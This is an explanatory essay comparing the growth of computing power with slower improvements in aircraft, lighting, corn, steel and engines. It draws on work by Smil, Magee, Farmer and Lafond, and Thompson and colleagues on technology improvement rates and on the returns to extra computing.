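# Why computing power has grown far faster than aircraft, medicine, food and industry have improved

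## How much faster has computing power grown than other technologies?

Computing power is the number of elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, that a computer can perform per second. A desktop computer today has roughly a hundred million times the computing power of a machine from the early 1970s. Very little else has improved nearly as much. Airliners cruise at about the same speed as they did in 1958, American corn yields rise by about 2 percent a year, and US income per person has grown at about that rate for a century and a half.

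Engineers and economists have long argued about why so much computing has produced such ordinary gains in real-world capability (the speed, yield, cures or cost per unit that a physical technology delivers to its users). The question is more pressing now that AI companies are buying computing power faster than anyone has before.

### Transistors, operations and dollars

A computer chip is a piece of silicon with many transistors on it. A transistor is a switch with no moving parts. A voltage on one contact, the gate, controls whether current flows between two others. A handful of transistors wired together can test whether two signals are both on, and a few thousand can multiply two numbers. A chip with more transistors can hold more of these circuits and run them at the same time.

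In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip had doubled within the year, and he expected that pace to continue in the short term. In 1975 he lengthened the doubling time to two years. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. No physical principle requires this doubling. *Moore's Law, past and future*, a Soft Machines essay on the physics and economics of chips, describes the law as a self-fulfilling prophecy because it served as an organising principle for the industry and its suppliers.

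For decades, the number of transistors on a chip was a good guide to how many operations it could perform per second. As transistors shrank, they switched faster. The power a chip used also depended on its area rather than on how many transistors it held, a relation engineers call Dennard scaling. Each generation of chips therefore had more and faster transistors, and computing power grew about 50 percent a year from the mid-1980s to the mid-2000s, more than a thousandfold in all, according to Soft Machines. Around 2004, Dennard scaling ended, heat stalled clock speeds, and manufacturers began to put several processors, or cores, on each chip. Extra cores help a lot with jobs that split into independent parts, but much less with jobs in which every step must wait for the one before.

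Anyone deciding whether to replace a laboratory test or a clerk with a computer needs to know how much computing a dollar buys. The economist William Nordhaus built the best-known long-run series of this measure. Coyle and Hampton (2023) explain in *Twenty-first century progress in computing* that he converted each machine's speed into standard operations per second, with calculation by hand set at 1. He then calculated the cost of owning the machine for a year, assuming 10 percent real interest, 10 percent depreciation and 2,000 hours of use. By his figures, the cost of a computation fell by a factor of about 10,000 between 1990 and 2010.

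### The rates outside computing

Vaclav Smil, who writes on the history of energy and materials, calculated the equivalent rates for several older technologies in *Moore's Curse* (IEEE Spectrum). The table lists them, and its last column shows what each rate would amount to if it held for fifty years.

| Technology | Period | Change per year | Improvement over 50 years at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
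| US corn, average yield | since 1950 | +2% | 2.7-fold |
| Steam turbogenerators, share of heat turned into electricity | 20th century | +1.5% | 2.1-fold |
| The same, but ending with the combined-cycle gas plants of 2000 | 1900–2000 | +1.8% | 2.4-fold |
| Indoor lighting, light per watt | 1881–2014 | +2.6% | 3.6-fold |
| Outdoor lighting, light per watt | 1881–2014 | +3.1% | 4.6-fold |
| Intercontinental travel speed (35 to 885 km/h) | 1900–1958 | +5.6% | 15-fold |
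| Intercontinental travel speed | since 1958 | about 0 | none |
| New US cars, miles per gallon (13.5 to 37) | 1973–2014 | +2.5% | 3.4-fold |
| Energy per tonne of steel (about 50 to under 20 gigajoules) | 1950–2010 | −1.7% | 2.4-fold |
| Components on a microchip | since the 1960s | +46% | 165 million-fold |

Unlike the other technologies, travel speed improved quickly and then stopped. During the shift from ocean liners to jets, it improved about twice as fast as anything else outside chips. Since then it has barely changed, and the Boeing 787 cruises only a few percent faster than the Boeing 707 of 1958. An average since 1900 would hide both the rapid growth and the later plateau, which coincides with the microchip era.

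Smil's figure of 46 percent a year for chips needs correcting. He equates it with a doubling every 18 months, but that requires growth of 59 percent a year; at 46 percent, doubling takes about 22 months. The error probably comes from using the formula for continuous growth, in which the natural logarithm of 2 divided by 1.5 years gives 0.46. His 5.6 percent for travel speed seems to have the same origin, since going from 35 to 885 km/h in 58 years takes 5.7 percent a year with ordinary compounding and 5.6 percent with the continuous formula. The two methods give almost the same result for growth as slow as that of corn or steel, so the other figures in the table don't need correcting, but the difference is large for chips. Over fifty years, growth of 59 percent a year multiplies a quantity by about 11 billion, and growth of 46 percent by about 165 million.

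The lower figure is the one that fits the record. Compounded over fifty years, growth of 46 percent a year multiplies a quantity by 1.46⁵⁰, or about 165 million, while growth of 2 percent a year multiplies it by 1.02⁵⁰, or about 2.7. A yearly rate 23 times higher therefore produces a growth factor some 60 million times larger. Smil describes the difference as an order of magnitude, which if anything understates the gap in yearly rates and doesn't reflect the far larger gap in total growth.

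Some technologies other than chips have also improved quickly. In 2026, David Roodman and Lynette Bye of the research group Epoch AI compared the price declines of several technologies. By their figures, the price of DNA sequencing has fallen faster than that of computing, while the price of lithium batteries has fallen about a third as fast as computing's. Smil's list leans towards heavy, old and essential things like grain, steel, electricity and transport. That is only one possible selection, though a reasonable one, since most of material life depends on them.

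### A hundred million times the computing, and how much more output?

The Stanford economist Charles Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that desktop computers have 100 million times more transistors than in the 1970s, but their users are plainly not 100 million times more productive. The transistor figure follows from Moore's law, since a 100-million-fold increase requires between 26 and 27 doublings, which take about 53 years at two years each.

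The figure is approximate, but the argument would be the same if the true factor were ten million or a billion. The working paper counts transistors, whereas the published essay, as quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), compares the computing power on a desk with that of the best computers of the early 1970s. These two measures diverged in the mid-2000s, when adding transistors stopped increasing speed.

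A more serious problem, which also affects Smil's table, is that transistor counts measure an input used to make other things, while corn per hectare measures an output. Nobody would expect a hundred million times as much fertiliser to produce a hundred million times as much corn, and it isn't obvious that computing should behave differently. A like-for-like comparison would measure improvements in what people make with computers, such as weather forecasts, wing designs and drugs.

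Economists typically distinguish inputs from output with a production function, a formula that relates the two. It can be written as Y = A × F(L, K, C), where Y is output, L is labour, K is machines and buildings, C is computing, and A is how well the producer turns these inputs into output. For an aircraft maker, L would include its engineers, K its wind tunnels and assembly halls, and C the operations its computers perform.

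Most production functions have diminishing returns, meaning that each additional unit of an input adds less output than the one before when the other inputs are held fixed. If, for illustration, output rises with computing to the power 0.05, then ten times the computing yields 12 percent more output, and a hundred million times the computing yields about two and a half times as much output. An input can therefore grow very quickly while output grows slowly, even if nobody wastes anything or makes a mistake.

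Growth in total factor productivity, or TFP, is the output growth that growth in labour and capital doesn't explain. If a country's output grows 3 percent in a year and additional workers and machines account for 2 percentage points of that, TFP grew 1 percent. Economists treat TFP growth as a rough measure of improvements in technology and organisation, although it also includes measurement errors. They usually use it to judge whether computing has made an economy more efficient or only added to its equipment.

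### Did computing itself stall?

One possible explanation for slow progress elsewhere is that computing stopped getting cheaper. This is plausible because productivity growth slowed in many rich countries from the mid-2000s, just as clock speeds stalled. To test it, Coyle and Hampton estimated how fast the cost of a given amount of computation fell in 2000–2005, 2005–2015 and 2015–2022. They linked scores from successive versions of a standard set of industry test programs into one series and matched the processors to their prices.

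Over the whole period the cost fell about a hundredfold on average. It fell almost a thousandfold on tests of how many tasks a machine completes in a given time, but little more than tenfold on tests of how quickly it finishes a single task. One would expect this difference after manufacturers switched from making processors faster to using more of them.

The paper prints its yearly rates as percentages, but they are changes in base-10 logarithms, which makes them look much smaller than they are. Converted into ordinary percentages, the average cost of computation on general-purpose processors fell about 36 percent a year up to 2005, 19 percent a year in the next decade, and 3 percent a year from 2015 to 2022. The abstract dates the slowdown to the mid-2010s, but the paper's regressions also show a clear slowdown after 2005, at least for the cost of computation on these processors.

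Computing therefore slowed down in two steps, though in the decade when productivity growth first disappointed, the amount of computation a dollar could buy still grew about eightfold. In the last period, the cost of computation on ordinary processors fell by only 3 percent a year, the same pace at which Smil's light bulbs improved. Costs rose on one of the four tests behind that average, and without it the fall is nearer 9 percent a year. Costs also kept falling by about 17 percent a year after 2015 on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many simple calculations at once. Their makers designed them for video and games, and AI developers adopted them because AI programs consist largely of multiplying big tables of numbers.

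Coyle and Hampton conclude that computational power is "in no way the binding constraint" on productivity. They point instead to skills, organisation and the other investments that firms must make before computers raise productivity. Their price data support the first claim better than the second, because prices can show that computing was plentiful but not which of the other ingredients was scarce.

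### How fast AI computing grows now

According to Soft Machines, the supply of computing grew exponentially in the 1980s and 1990s, and people had to find uses for it. With AI, demand is now growing exponentially, and it is unclear whether supply can keep up. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Juniewicz and You (2026) estimate for Epoch AI that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. This is much faster than Moore's law but slower than the roughly sixfold growth in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out. Epoch AI sees some sign of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may only be a lull between two generations of chips.

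Most of this 2.5-fold annual growth comes from buyers spending more. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more performance each year since 2023, after inflation. That is a doubling every 1.7 years, close to the historical pace. Dividing the 2.5-fold growth by this improvement suggests that spending has risen by roughly two thirds a year. The computing used to train the leading language models has grown faster, fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training them has risen 3.5-fold a year. The largest known AI data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips.

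Building more data centers adds computing power, but a second data center costs about as much as the first. Soft Machines calls such growth fundamentally linear. Under Moore's law, smaller transistors give everyone more computing for the same money, and for decades each shrink was as large in proportion as the last. Soft Machines reports that this shrinking has slowed markedly since 2020. Much of the H100's advantage over earlier chips came from more efficient ways of representing numbers and doing arithmetic with them, and the essay raises the question of how often engineers can repeat such improvements.

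The work that chips can do is growing faster than their raw computing capacity. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out tasks of many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while plain computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) comes closer to measuring output by tracking the lowest price at which any AI model could reach a fixed score on tests of mathematics, science and games. That price fell about 13-fold a year. Answering three quarters of a set of doctoral-level science questions correctly cost about 30 cents a question with one OpenAI model and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents with another. Roodman and Bye warn that test scores are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. The scores also do not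 show whether AI has made goods such as steel cheaper.

### What people conclude from the gap

Smil argues that the doubling of transistors is no guide to technical progress in general, and that people who have watched it come to expect hypersonic airliners and printed hearts on a similar timetable. The table supports his warning against extrapolating from chips to other technologies. But it records only past rates, so it cannot by itself show that those rates must stay the same.

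Magnus Vinding (2021), in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, goes further, arguing that economic growth is unlikely to accelerate dramatically soon, partly because chips and many other technologies are approaching physical limits. He also argued that the rapid growth of AI computing between 2012 and 2018 had not lasted and was too expensive to sustain. That second claim now looks wrong, because AI computing has grown fivefold a year since 2020 and companies have been willing to pay for it.

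Jones accepts the same history but expects a different future. He told an audience in February 2026 that growth could explode, "but slowly". He expects the gains from automation to come late, because the essential tasks that machines cannot yet do hold back the whole economy, and to become very large once machines can do nearly all of those tasks.

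## Why do some technologies improve faster than others?

Comparing an input such as computing power with an output such as an airliner's speed may be unfair. A machine's rate of improvement also depends heavily on how engineers measure it.

### How the choice of measure changes the rate

Airliners cruise no faster now than they did in 1958. Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains*, multiply an aircraft's speed by the number of passengers it carries. On that measure, aircraft improved by about 13 percent a year between 1926 and 1975, or roughly 400-fold. Airliners of the mid-1920s already flew at around 150 km/h, so speed accounts for about a sixfold gain and bigger cabins for most of the rest. Airlines probably care more about the cost per seat-mile, which is the cost of moving one seat one mile. That cost can fall even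 when speed doesn't rise, because a larger cabin spreads the crew's pay over more seats and a better engine burns less fuel.

Lighting gives a similar result. Smil's figure of 2.6 percent a year for indoor lighting measures light per watt. Triulzi and Magee measure light per dollar, which also depends on the prices of bulbs and electricity, and they get nearly 5 percent a year for incandescent bulbs alone. William Nordhaus found a similar problem in economic statistics in the 1990s. Official price indexes tracked the prices of lamps and fuel, and when he calculated the price of light itself, he found that they had missed most of the fall in it.

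Using a different measure can therefore change a technology's measured rate of improvement from zero to 13 percent a year. That is still far below the 44 percent a year by which the number of transistors on a chip grew in the same dataset. The objection about inputs is also weaker than it looks, because steel, plastics and electricity are inputs too. One can compare the cost of a transistor with the cost of a kilogram of polyethylene because neither is a final product.

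*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) compares cost histories for 66 technologies, 53 of which showed a statistically significant fall in cost. The costs of transistors, memory chips, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing fell fastest, by 30 to 57 percent a year (converted from the paper's logarithmic rates). The other 48 fell by 1 to 11 percent a year, including solar panels at about 10 percent and milk at 2 percent. Corn and crude oil showed no reliable decline, and coal costs about what it did in 1890, after inflation. The cost of nuclear electricity rose.

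Farmer and Lafond used whatever cost histories they could find, so their sample contains many industrial chemicals, often with records that stop in the early 1970s. They also warn that few products stay the same long enough for a clean comparison. A television today is very different from one made in 1970, and a cost series that treats them as the same product understates the progress. These problems probably make the measured rates for individual products less accurate, but they are unlikely to have produced the wide gap between the five fast technologies and everything else.

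### What the fast technologies have in common

Christopher Magee, an engineer at MIT, began comparing other technologies with Moore's law in 2003, according to MIT News. His group sorts inventions into domains, each made up of inventions that do the same job using the same scientific principles. Batteries and capacitors belong to different domains, for example, although both store energy. For each domain, the group looks for a measure of what users get per unit of something scarce, such as power per kilogram or light per dollar.

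*Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2014) found that such measures improved roughly exponentially in all 28 domains it studied. Triulzi and Magee later published the data for 30 domains. The table shows a selection, again converted into ordinary yearly percentages. It gives the years the data cover, though for some long series the researchers fitted only the points after 1976.

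| Technology | Measure | Years | Improvement per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optical fibre links | data rate × distance, per dollar | 1988–2002 | 92% |
| Processor chips | transistors per chip | 1972–2006 | 44% |
| Electronic computers | operations per second | 1943–2007 | 39% |
| DNA sequencing | base pairs read per dollar | 1970–2004 | 34% |
| Aircraft | passengers × speed | 1926–1975 | 13% |
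| Solar panels | watts per dollar | 1968–2009 | 10% |
| Batteries | energy per kilogram | 1970–2004 | 7% |
| Combustion engines | power per kilogram | 1896–2002 | 6% |
| Incandescent lamps | light per dollar | 1883–1990 | 5% |
| Electric motors | power per kilogram | 1881–1993 | 3% |
| Hybrid corn | bushels per acre | 1996–2015 | 1% |

The fastest-improving technologies handle information, and the slowest handle energy or matter. 3D printing appears to be an exception, improving by about 46 percent a year. But that high rate combines five modest gains, because the measure multiplies printing speed by the volume of the object and divides by layer thickness, machine size and cost. The rate is also based on only five data points.

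Anuraag Singh, Triulzi and Magee extended the comparison to almost every patented technology in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020). They divided US patents into 1,757 domains and predicted each domain's rate of improvement from the position of its patents in the citation network. A domain is predicted to improve quickly if many chains of citations run through its patents. The average predicted rate was 19 percent a year, and drugs, motors and drilling were predicted to improve slowly. According to MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*, the predictions range from 2 percent a year for devices that remove hair and wrinkles to 216 percent for certain information exchange systems. More than 80 percent of the domains are predicted to improve by less than 25 percent a year, and most of those predicted to improve faster than chips are software.

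The prediction for any one domain is not very reliable. Among the domains where Triulzi and Magee could compare patent-based estimates with measured rates, the estimate for aircraft was about half the measured rate and the estimate for hybrid corn was four times too high. Most of the very fast domains are in software, and Singh told MIT News that people have seldom measured software performance over long periods. The general pattern, in which most technologies improve slowly and a few improve very fast, is more believable because it also appears in the measured technologies.

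How fast a technology improves seems to depend more on the technology itself than on how much effort inventors put into it. *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data* (Benson and Magee, 2015) found a strong correlation (0.76) between a domain's rate of improvement and how often other inventors cited its patents soon after publication. The number of patents in a domain, however, was almost no help in predicting its rate. Patent counts are only a rough measure of effort, but if effort were the main cause, they should be at least somewhat related to the rate of improvement.

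### When changing one part means changing others

*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) proposes one such cause. It models a machine or an industrial process as a set of parts, each with its own cost. A change to one part affects the costs of *d* parts, including that part. If *d* is 1, engineers can change each part without affecting the others, but if *d* is 4, every change also alters the costs of three other parts.

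Improvement in the model is trial and error:

1. Pick a part at random.
2. Find all the parts that a change to it would affect.
3. Draw a new cost at random for each of them.
4. Keep the new versions if together they cost less than the old ones, and otherwise go back to the old ones.

Suppose that every part of a machine costs 10 cents, and that a new version can cost anything from nothing to a dollar, with every price equally likely. If *d* is 1, a new version beats the old one when it costs less than 10 cents, which happens once in 10 attempts. If *d* is 2, the two new parts together must cost less than 20 cents. All possible pairs of prices form a square with sides of one dollar, and the pairs that qualify fill a triangle in one corner with an area of ½ × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02, so only one attempt in 50 succeeds. The same calculation for larger *d* gives the following odds.

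| Parts affected by each change (*d*) | Odds of success when parts cost 10 cents | Odds when parts cost 5 cents | Total attempts needed to halve the cost again |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 20 | 2 times as many |
| 2 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 200 | 4 times as many |
| 3 | 1 in 222 | 1 in 1,778 | 8 times as many |
| 4 | 1 in 938 | 1 in 15,000 | 16 times as many |

Progress gets harder in every row, because a good design is harder to beat than a bad one. But it gets harder much faster when the parts depend on each other. In the long run the cost *c* after *t* attempts follows

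c ∝ t^(−1/(γd)),

where γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single part and equals 1 in the example. A hundredfold fall in cost takes a hundred times as many attempts if *d* is 1, and a million times as many if *d* is 3. With *d* at 3, each doubling of attempts cuts the cost by about 20 percent. That is a common figure in industrial records, which usually count units produced because nobody counts attempts.

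In real machines, some parts affect many others and some affect few. McNerney and colleagues show that the part that is hardest to improve eventually makes up most of the machine's cost and determines how fast the total cost falls. In one of their simulations, one part of a seven-part machine could improve only through changes that affected four parts at once. The machine's total cost eventually fell as slowly as if every part had been like that one, and it fell in rare, large steps.

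The model understates what engineers can do, because it assumes that they guess at random, learn nothing from earlier attempts, and cannot change the connections between parts. Designers can often remove connections, for example by agreeing on a standard plug so that either side can change without the other. Physics limits how many connections they can remove, and it limits chips much less than machines that carry power.

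*Artifact interactions retard technological improvement* (Basnet and Magee, 2017) takes its explanation from the engineer Daniel Whitney. A logic gate only has to pass on a signal. Chip designers make each gate draw very little power from the one before it, so they can change one without disturbing its neighbours. An engine has to pass on as much power as possible, so its parts must match closely, and changing one spoils the match. High power also produces heat and vibration on a similar scale, and engineers spend much of their time on these side effects. Where weight matters, they give one part several jobs. A wing provides lift, holds fuel and often carries the engines, so a designer who makes it thinner has to consider all three.

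Basnet and Magee tested the idea on 27 domains. In about 100 of the most-cited patents from each, they counted six words or word stems that tend to appear when one part of a design causes trouble for another. These included "prevent", "undesirable" and "overcome". Domains with fewer of these words improved faster. The correlation between the improvement rate and the inverse of the word count was 0.56, which corresponds to a bit under a third of the variation in rates. It stayed positive in all 20 random subsets of the domains they tested.

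This is supporting evidence, though counting words is a crude way to measure how a machine's parts depend on each other. Aircraft patents contained the most trouble words of any domain, yet aircraft improved by 13 percent a year on the passengers-times-speed measure, faster than batteries, engines or motors. Either the word count is a poor measure of aircraft complexity, or something else offset that complexity. Increased size plausibly did, since much of the gain came from building larger planes.

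### Why shrinking a transistor pays so well

How much a machine's performance changes with its size depends on geometry. Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, calculate this effect for chips, furnaces and engines. If a chipmaker halves the length and width of a transistor, four fit in the space of one. Under the old scaling rules, each also switched twice as fast, so the same piece of silicon performed eight times as many operations per second. Computing per unit of volume therefore grew with the inverse cube of the transistor's size. Farmer and Lafond add that smaller transistors used less power and cost less per computation. Chipmakers didn't have to trade these benefits against each other, as designers of wings and engines usually do.

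A blast furnace improves as it gets bigger, but much more slowly than a transistor improves as it shrinks. Doubling the furnace's height and width multiplies its volume, and so its output, by eight. Its cost depends mostly on its surface area, which grows fourfold. Output per dollar therefore doubles, which is a quarter of the gain from halving the size of a transistor. Records of actual furnaces fit this fairly well. Doubling capacity raised the cost by about 60 percent, so each dollar bought about 25 percent more capacity.

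Combustion engines gain even less. A larger engine loses a smaller share of its heat through its walls, so its power per unit of volume follows A − B/s, where *s* is its size and A and B are constants. If B is a fifth of A, doubling the size from 1 to 2 raises the power per unit of volume from 0.8 to 0.9 of the maximum, and any further enlargement adds less than 0.1. Wings get worse as they grow, because doubling a wing's span, width and thickness makes it eight times as heavy but gives it only four times the area, and so four times the lift at a given speed.

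The gains from shrinking can also continue for much longer. Halving a transistor's size ten times would multiply computing per unit of volume by about a billion under Dennard scaling. Doubling a furnace's size ten times would improve output per dollar about a thousandfold, but the furnace would be several kilometres tall. Chips lost part of this advantage when Dennard scaling ended, because halving the size of their transistors no longer doubled their speed.

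Basnet and Magee combine size and complexity in one equation:

rate of improvement = K × A / d.

K is the rate at which useful ideas accumulate across science and engineering, and the model makes it the same for every technology. A now stands for how strongly performance responds to a change in size, about 3 for a shrinking transistor and at most 1 for a furnace or an engine. As before, *d* is the number of parts each change affects. Chips improved about seven times as fast as combustion engines. The difference in A accounts for a factor of three, which leaves a little over two for the difference in *d*. Basnet and Magee admit that two technologies are too few for a real test, and nobody has yet measured A and *d* separately across many fields.

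If the equation is roughly right, it explains much of the gap, because the yearly rates it describes compound over decades. A gap this large can arise because chips respond three times as strongly to a change in size and have about half as many connections between parts, without chips being millions of times easier to improve.

### How much do physical limits explain?

A simpler explanation, from Vinding, is that many machines are already almost as good as they can get. He cites a list by the physicist Tom Murphy in which electric motors, pumps, battery charging, hydroelectric plants and power lines all operate at around 90 percent efficiency. A machine that turns 90 percent of its energy into useful work can get at most 11 percent more work from the same energy. Messages already cross the world at close to the speed of light. Vinding concludes that as more of the tools an economy depends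 on reach such limits, growth has to come from building more of them, and the tools that can no longer improve hold back the rest.

One reader replied that Murphy's examples were badly cherry-picked. Crushing rock is only about 1 percent efficient, and a typical field turns about 0.1 percent of its sunlight into food, though the maximum efficiency of photosynthesis is far below 100 percent. Heat pumps deliver about four units of heat per unit of electricity, while physics would allow about 30 when it is 10 degrees colder outside than inside. Vinding answered that he had meant the list as examples of important technologies near their limits and had not claimed they were typical.

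The figure for heat pumps comes from dividing the indoor temperature, measured from absolute zero, by the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures, which gives 293 / 10 ≈ 29. This overstates what engineers could achieve in a house, because heat flows only if the radiators are warmer than the room and the outdoor coil is colder than the air around it. With radiators at 40°C and a coil at 5°C, the limit drops to about 9. That still leaves room to double today's performance, so the reader's point holds in a weaker form.

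Limits explain why no machine's efficiency could have improved as much as chips have. Efficiency cannot exceed 100 percent, so a machine that starts at 10 percent can improve at most tenfold. To improve a hundred-million-fold, it would have to start at a millionth of one percent. Limits also explain why progress stopped in some other areas. Airliners, for example, stopped getting faster because drag rises steeply near the speed of sound.

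Physical limits are much less useful for explaining slow progress when a technology is still far from them. At Smil's rate of 1.5 percent a year, steam turbogenerators became about 4.4 times as efficient over the twentieth century. In 1900 they had less than a quarter of the efficiency they would later reach, yet they still improved slowly. A technology near its limit on one measure can also keep improving on others. Electric motors have little energy left to save, but their power per kilogram rose by about 3 percent a year in Triulzi and Magee's data. The blog Nintil reproduces Koh and Magee's charts of the long-run performance of energy technologies and reports that some are levelling off, but reports no general slowdown since the 1970s.

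Costs also depend on factors other than efficiency and the limits of what a machine can do. Farmer and Lafond note that scarcity can affect a resource's price, and that making electricity cleaner and safer has raised the cost of coal and nuclear power.

Limits therefore seem to explain most of the plateaus and why chip-like gains in efficiency are impossible, while geometry and the connections between parts probably explain more of the slow, steady rates. But a technology can be far from its limits and still improve slowly, as computing shows. The reader who objected to Murphy's list estimated that conventional computers could still become about 100,000 times more energy-efficient, yet the cost of a computation on ordinary processors fell only slowly after 2015.

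## How much does ten times more computing improve a result?

The value of extra computing is better judged from jobs that computers do themselves, where someone has recorded both the computing used and the quality of the result. Airliners and blast furnaces are a poor guide because they improved slowly for reasons that have little to do with computers. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected such records for five jobs: playing chess, playing Go, forecasting the weather, predicting the shapes of proteins and drilling for oil. Within each job, every tenfold increase in computing went with roughly the same gain, however much computing the users already had.

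### The five records

A chess program picks a move by looking ahead through the possible replies and judging the positions it reaches. If each player has ten possible moves at every turn, the program must judge 10,000 positions to look four turns ahead and a million to look six turns ahead. Looking one turn further takes ten times as much computing.

Chess programs gained an average of 242 Elo points from ten times the computing, according to results from 1957 to 2019 that Thompson and colleagues gathered. Chess federations use Elo points to rate players, and a player rated 242 points above an opponent can expect to score about 80 percent of the available points. The results up to 2006 came from games against people, and later ones came from games between programs, because people could no longer compete with them. The engineers of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry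 Kasparov in 1997, had planned on about 200 points for the same increase in computing.

After each player has moved once, a chess board can be in 400 different positions and a Go board in more than 130,000. Ten times the computing still gained Go programs 246 Elo points on average, almost the same as in chess, though results for individual programs varied much more. One likely reason for this variation is that a better search method, introduced in 2006, made programs stronger on the same machines.

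The weather data come from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). Its forecasts of daily high and low temperatures three days ahead were wrong by 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit on average in 1972 and by 3.0 degrees in 2017. The average error fell by about a third of a degree with each tenfold increase in NOAA's computing power.

A protein is a chain of small units that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does in the body. In a regular contest called CASP, researchers predict the shapes of proteins from their chains, and the organisers score each prediction from 0 to 100 by comparing it with the shape found in the laboratory. Ten times more computing was associated with a score 6.7 points higher. These scores don't measure how better predictions have affected drug development.

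To look for oil, a survey crew sends shock waves into the ground and records the echoes from layers of rock. A computer then solves wave equations to work out what arrangement of rock would produce those echoes. In the late 1970s computers could map only flat slices of the ground, but by 1982 they could map it in three dimensions. Drillers who use three-dimensional maps strike oil about 70 percent of the time, compared with 30 to 35 percent for those who don't. For BP's exploratory offshore wells, ten times more computing was associated with a success rate 43 percentage points higher, after adjusting for the easy oil running out.

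| Job | Measure | Observations | Gain from ten times the computing | R² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | Elo rating | 31 | 242 points | 0.88 |
| Go | Elo rating | 104 | 246 points | 0.49 |
| Weather, 3 days ahead | average temperature error | 22 | 0.33°F less | 0.94 |
| Weather, 7 days ahead | average temperature error | 18 | 0.30°F less | 0.73 |
| Protein shapes | CASP score, 0 to 100 | 5 | 6.7 points | 0.87 |
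| Oil (BP) | share of exploratory wells that succeed | 33 | 43 percentage points | 0.85 |

R² is the share of the variation in results that a straight line through the data accounts for. Thompson and colleagues conclude from this column that computing power explains 49 to 94 percent of the improvement in these fields.

### Exponential computing, linear improvement

The relation behind the table is

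Y = a + b × log₁₀ C,

where Y is the quality of the result, C is computing power, and b is the gain from each tenfold increase. Going from 1 unit of computing to 10 adds b, and so does going from a million units to ten million. To improve at a steady pace, users therefore need computing power that grows exponentially.

Economists usually assume a power law instead, Y = A × C^γ, in which ten times the computing multiplies the result by 10^γ. Suppose a chess program starts at 2,000 points. Under the first formula, with b at 242, five tenfold increases in computing raise it to 3,210. Under a power law with γ at 0.05, each tenfold increase adds about 12 percent, so the program ends at about 3,560.

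Thompson and colleagues fitted both formulas but couldn't clearly tell from their data which is better. The power law fits a little worse for chess, oil and the shorter-range weather forecasts, about equally well for proteins, and better for Go. The two are hard to distinguish because, when γ is very small, C^γ is close to 1 + γ × ln C over a wide range, which is the logarithmic formula. The exponents they found run from 0.02 to 0.11, compared with the estimates they quote of 0.25 to 0.4 for the effect of ordinary physical capital on national output. Under either formula, a small percentage increase in computing does almost nothing, and computing has mattered because the amount of it grew so much.

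The scale also affects how linear the improvement looks. Elo ratings are logarithmic, with a 400-point lead meaning tenfold odds. A gain of 242 points therefore multiplies the odds by about four. Measured by odds, chess programs' improvement followed a power law in computing power, with an exponent of 0.6. Temperature errors are easier to interpret because a degree means the same thing whatever computer the forecaster uses.

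### Forty-five years of weather forecasts

NOAA's computing power grew by 48.2 percent a year, according to Thompson and colleagues. Over the 45 years from 1972 to 2017, that is 45 × log₁₀ 1.482, or about 7.7 tenfold increases. If each one cut the error of a three-day forecast by a third of a degree, the error should have fallen by about 2.5 degrees. It fell by 2.8. (One of the paper's tables gives the growth rate as 51.3 percent, which would mean 8.1 tenfold increases and a fall of 2.7 degrees.) The close match shows that the arithmetic is consistent, but it isn't an independent test, because the third of a degree comes from the same data.

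An improvement of 2.8 degrees for roughly fifty million times the computing is more useful than it sounds. By the study's fitted lines, a seven-day forecast in 2017 was off by about 5 degrees, which made it more accurate than a three-day forecast in 1972.

Much of the computing goes into a finer grid. A physics-based weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and calculates how air, heat and moisture move between them. It averages out anything smaller than a box, such as a thunderstorm or a narrow valley. Halving the length, width and height of the boxes replaces each one with eight, so the calculation takes at least eight times as much computing. Halving only the length and width usually takes about as much, because there are four times as many boxes and the time steps must be half as long to keep weather from crossing a whole box within one step.

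The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which many meteorologists consider the best in the world, shrank the boxes in its model from 210 km wide in 1979 to 9 km in 2016. Halving the width takes eight times the computing, so this change alone takes nearly 13,000 times as much. Thompson and colleagues report that a 1 km model with more layers and variables would need a further 2,000-fold increase. Forecasters also run the same model many times from slightly different starting conditions, because tiny errors in those conditions grow quickly. Such a set of runs, called an ensemble, shows how uncertain a forecast is and can multiply the computing needed by 50 to 100.

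A forecaster on a flat budget can keep buying ten times more computing only while its price falls quickly. At the rate Coyle and Hampton found computing costs falling before 2005, the same money buys ten times as much computing after about 5 years. At the rate of the following decade, this takes 11 years, and at the 3 percent annual fall they found for ordinary processors after 2015, it takes about 75. Thompson and colleagues expected progress in many fields to slow for this reason.

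The gains must shrink at some point, because nobody can measure the atmosphere precisely enough to forecast it without error. If the straight line continued, nine more tenfold increases in computing would bring the three-day error to zero, which at NOAA's historical pace would happen around 2070.

### How much of the gain came from the computing?

Some of these numbers rest on little data. For proteins, Thompson and colleagues went through about 200 papers and found usable computing figures in five, including those on Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 1 and 2. They guessed the figure for AlphaFold 1 from a similar program. With so few points, the 95 percent range around the 6.7 runs from about 2 to 11.

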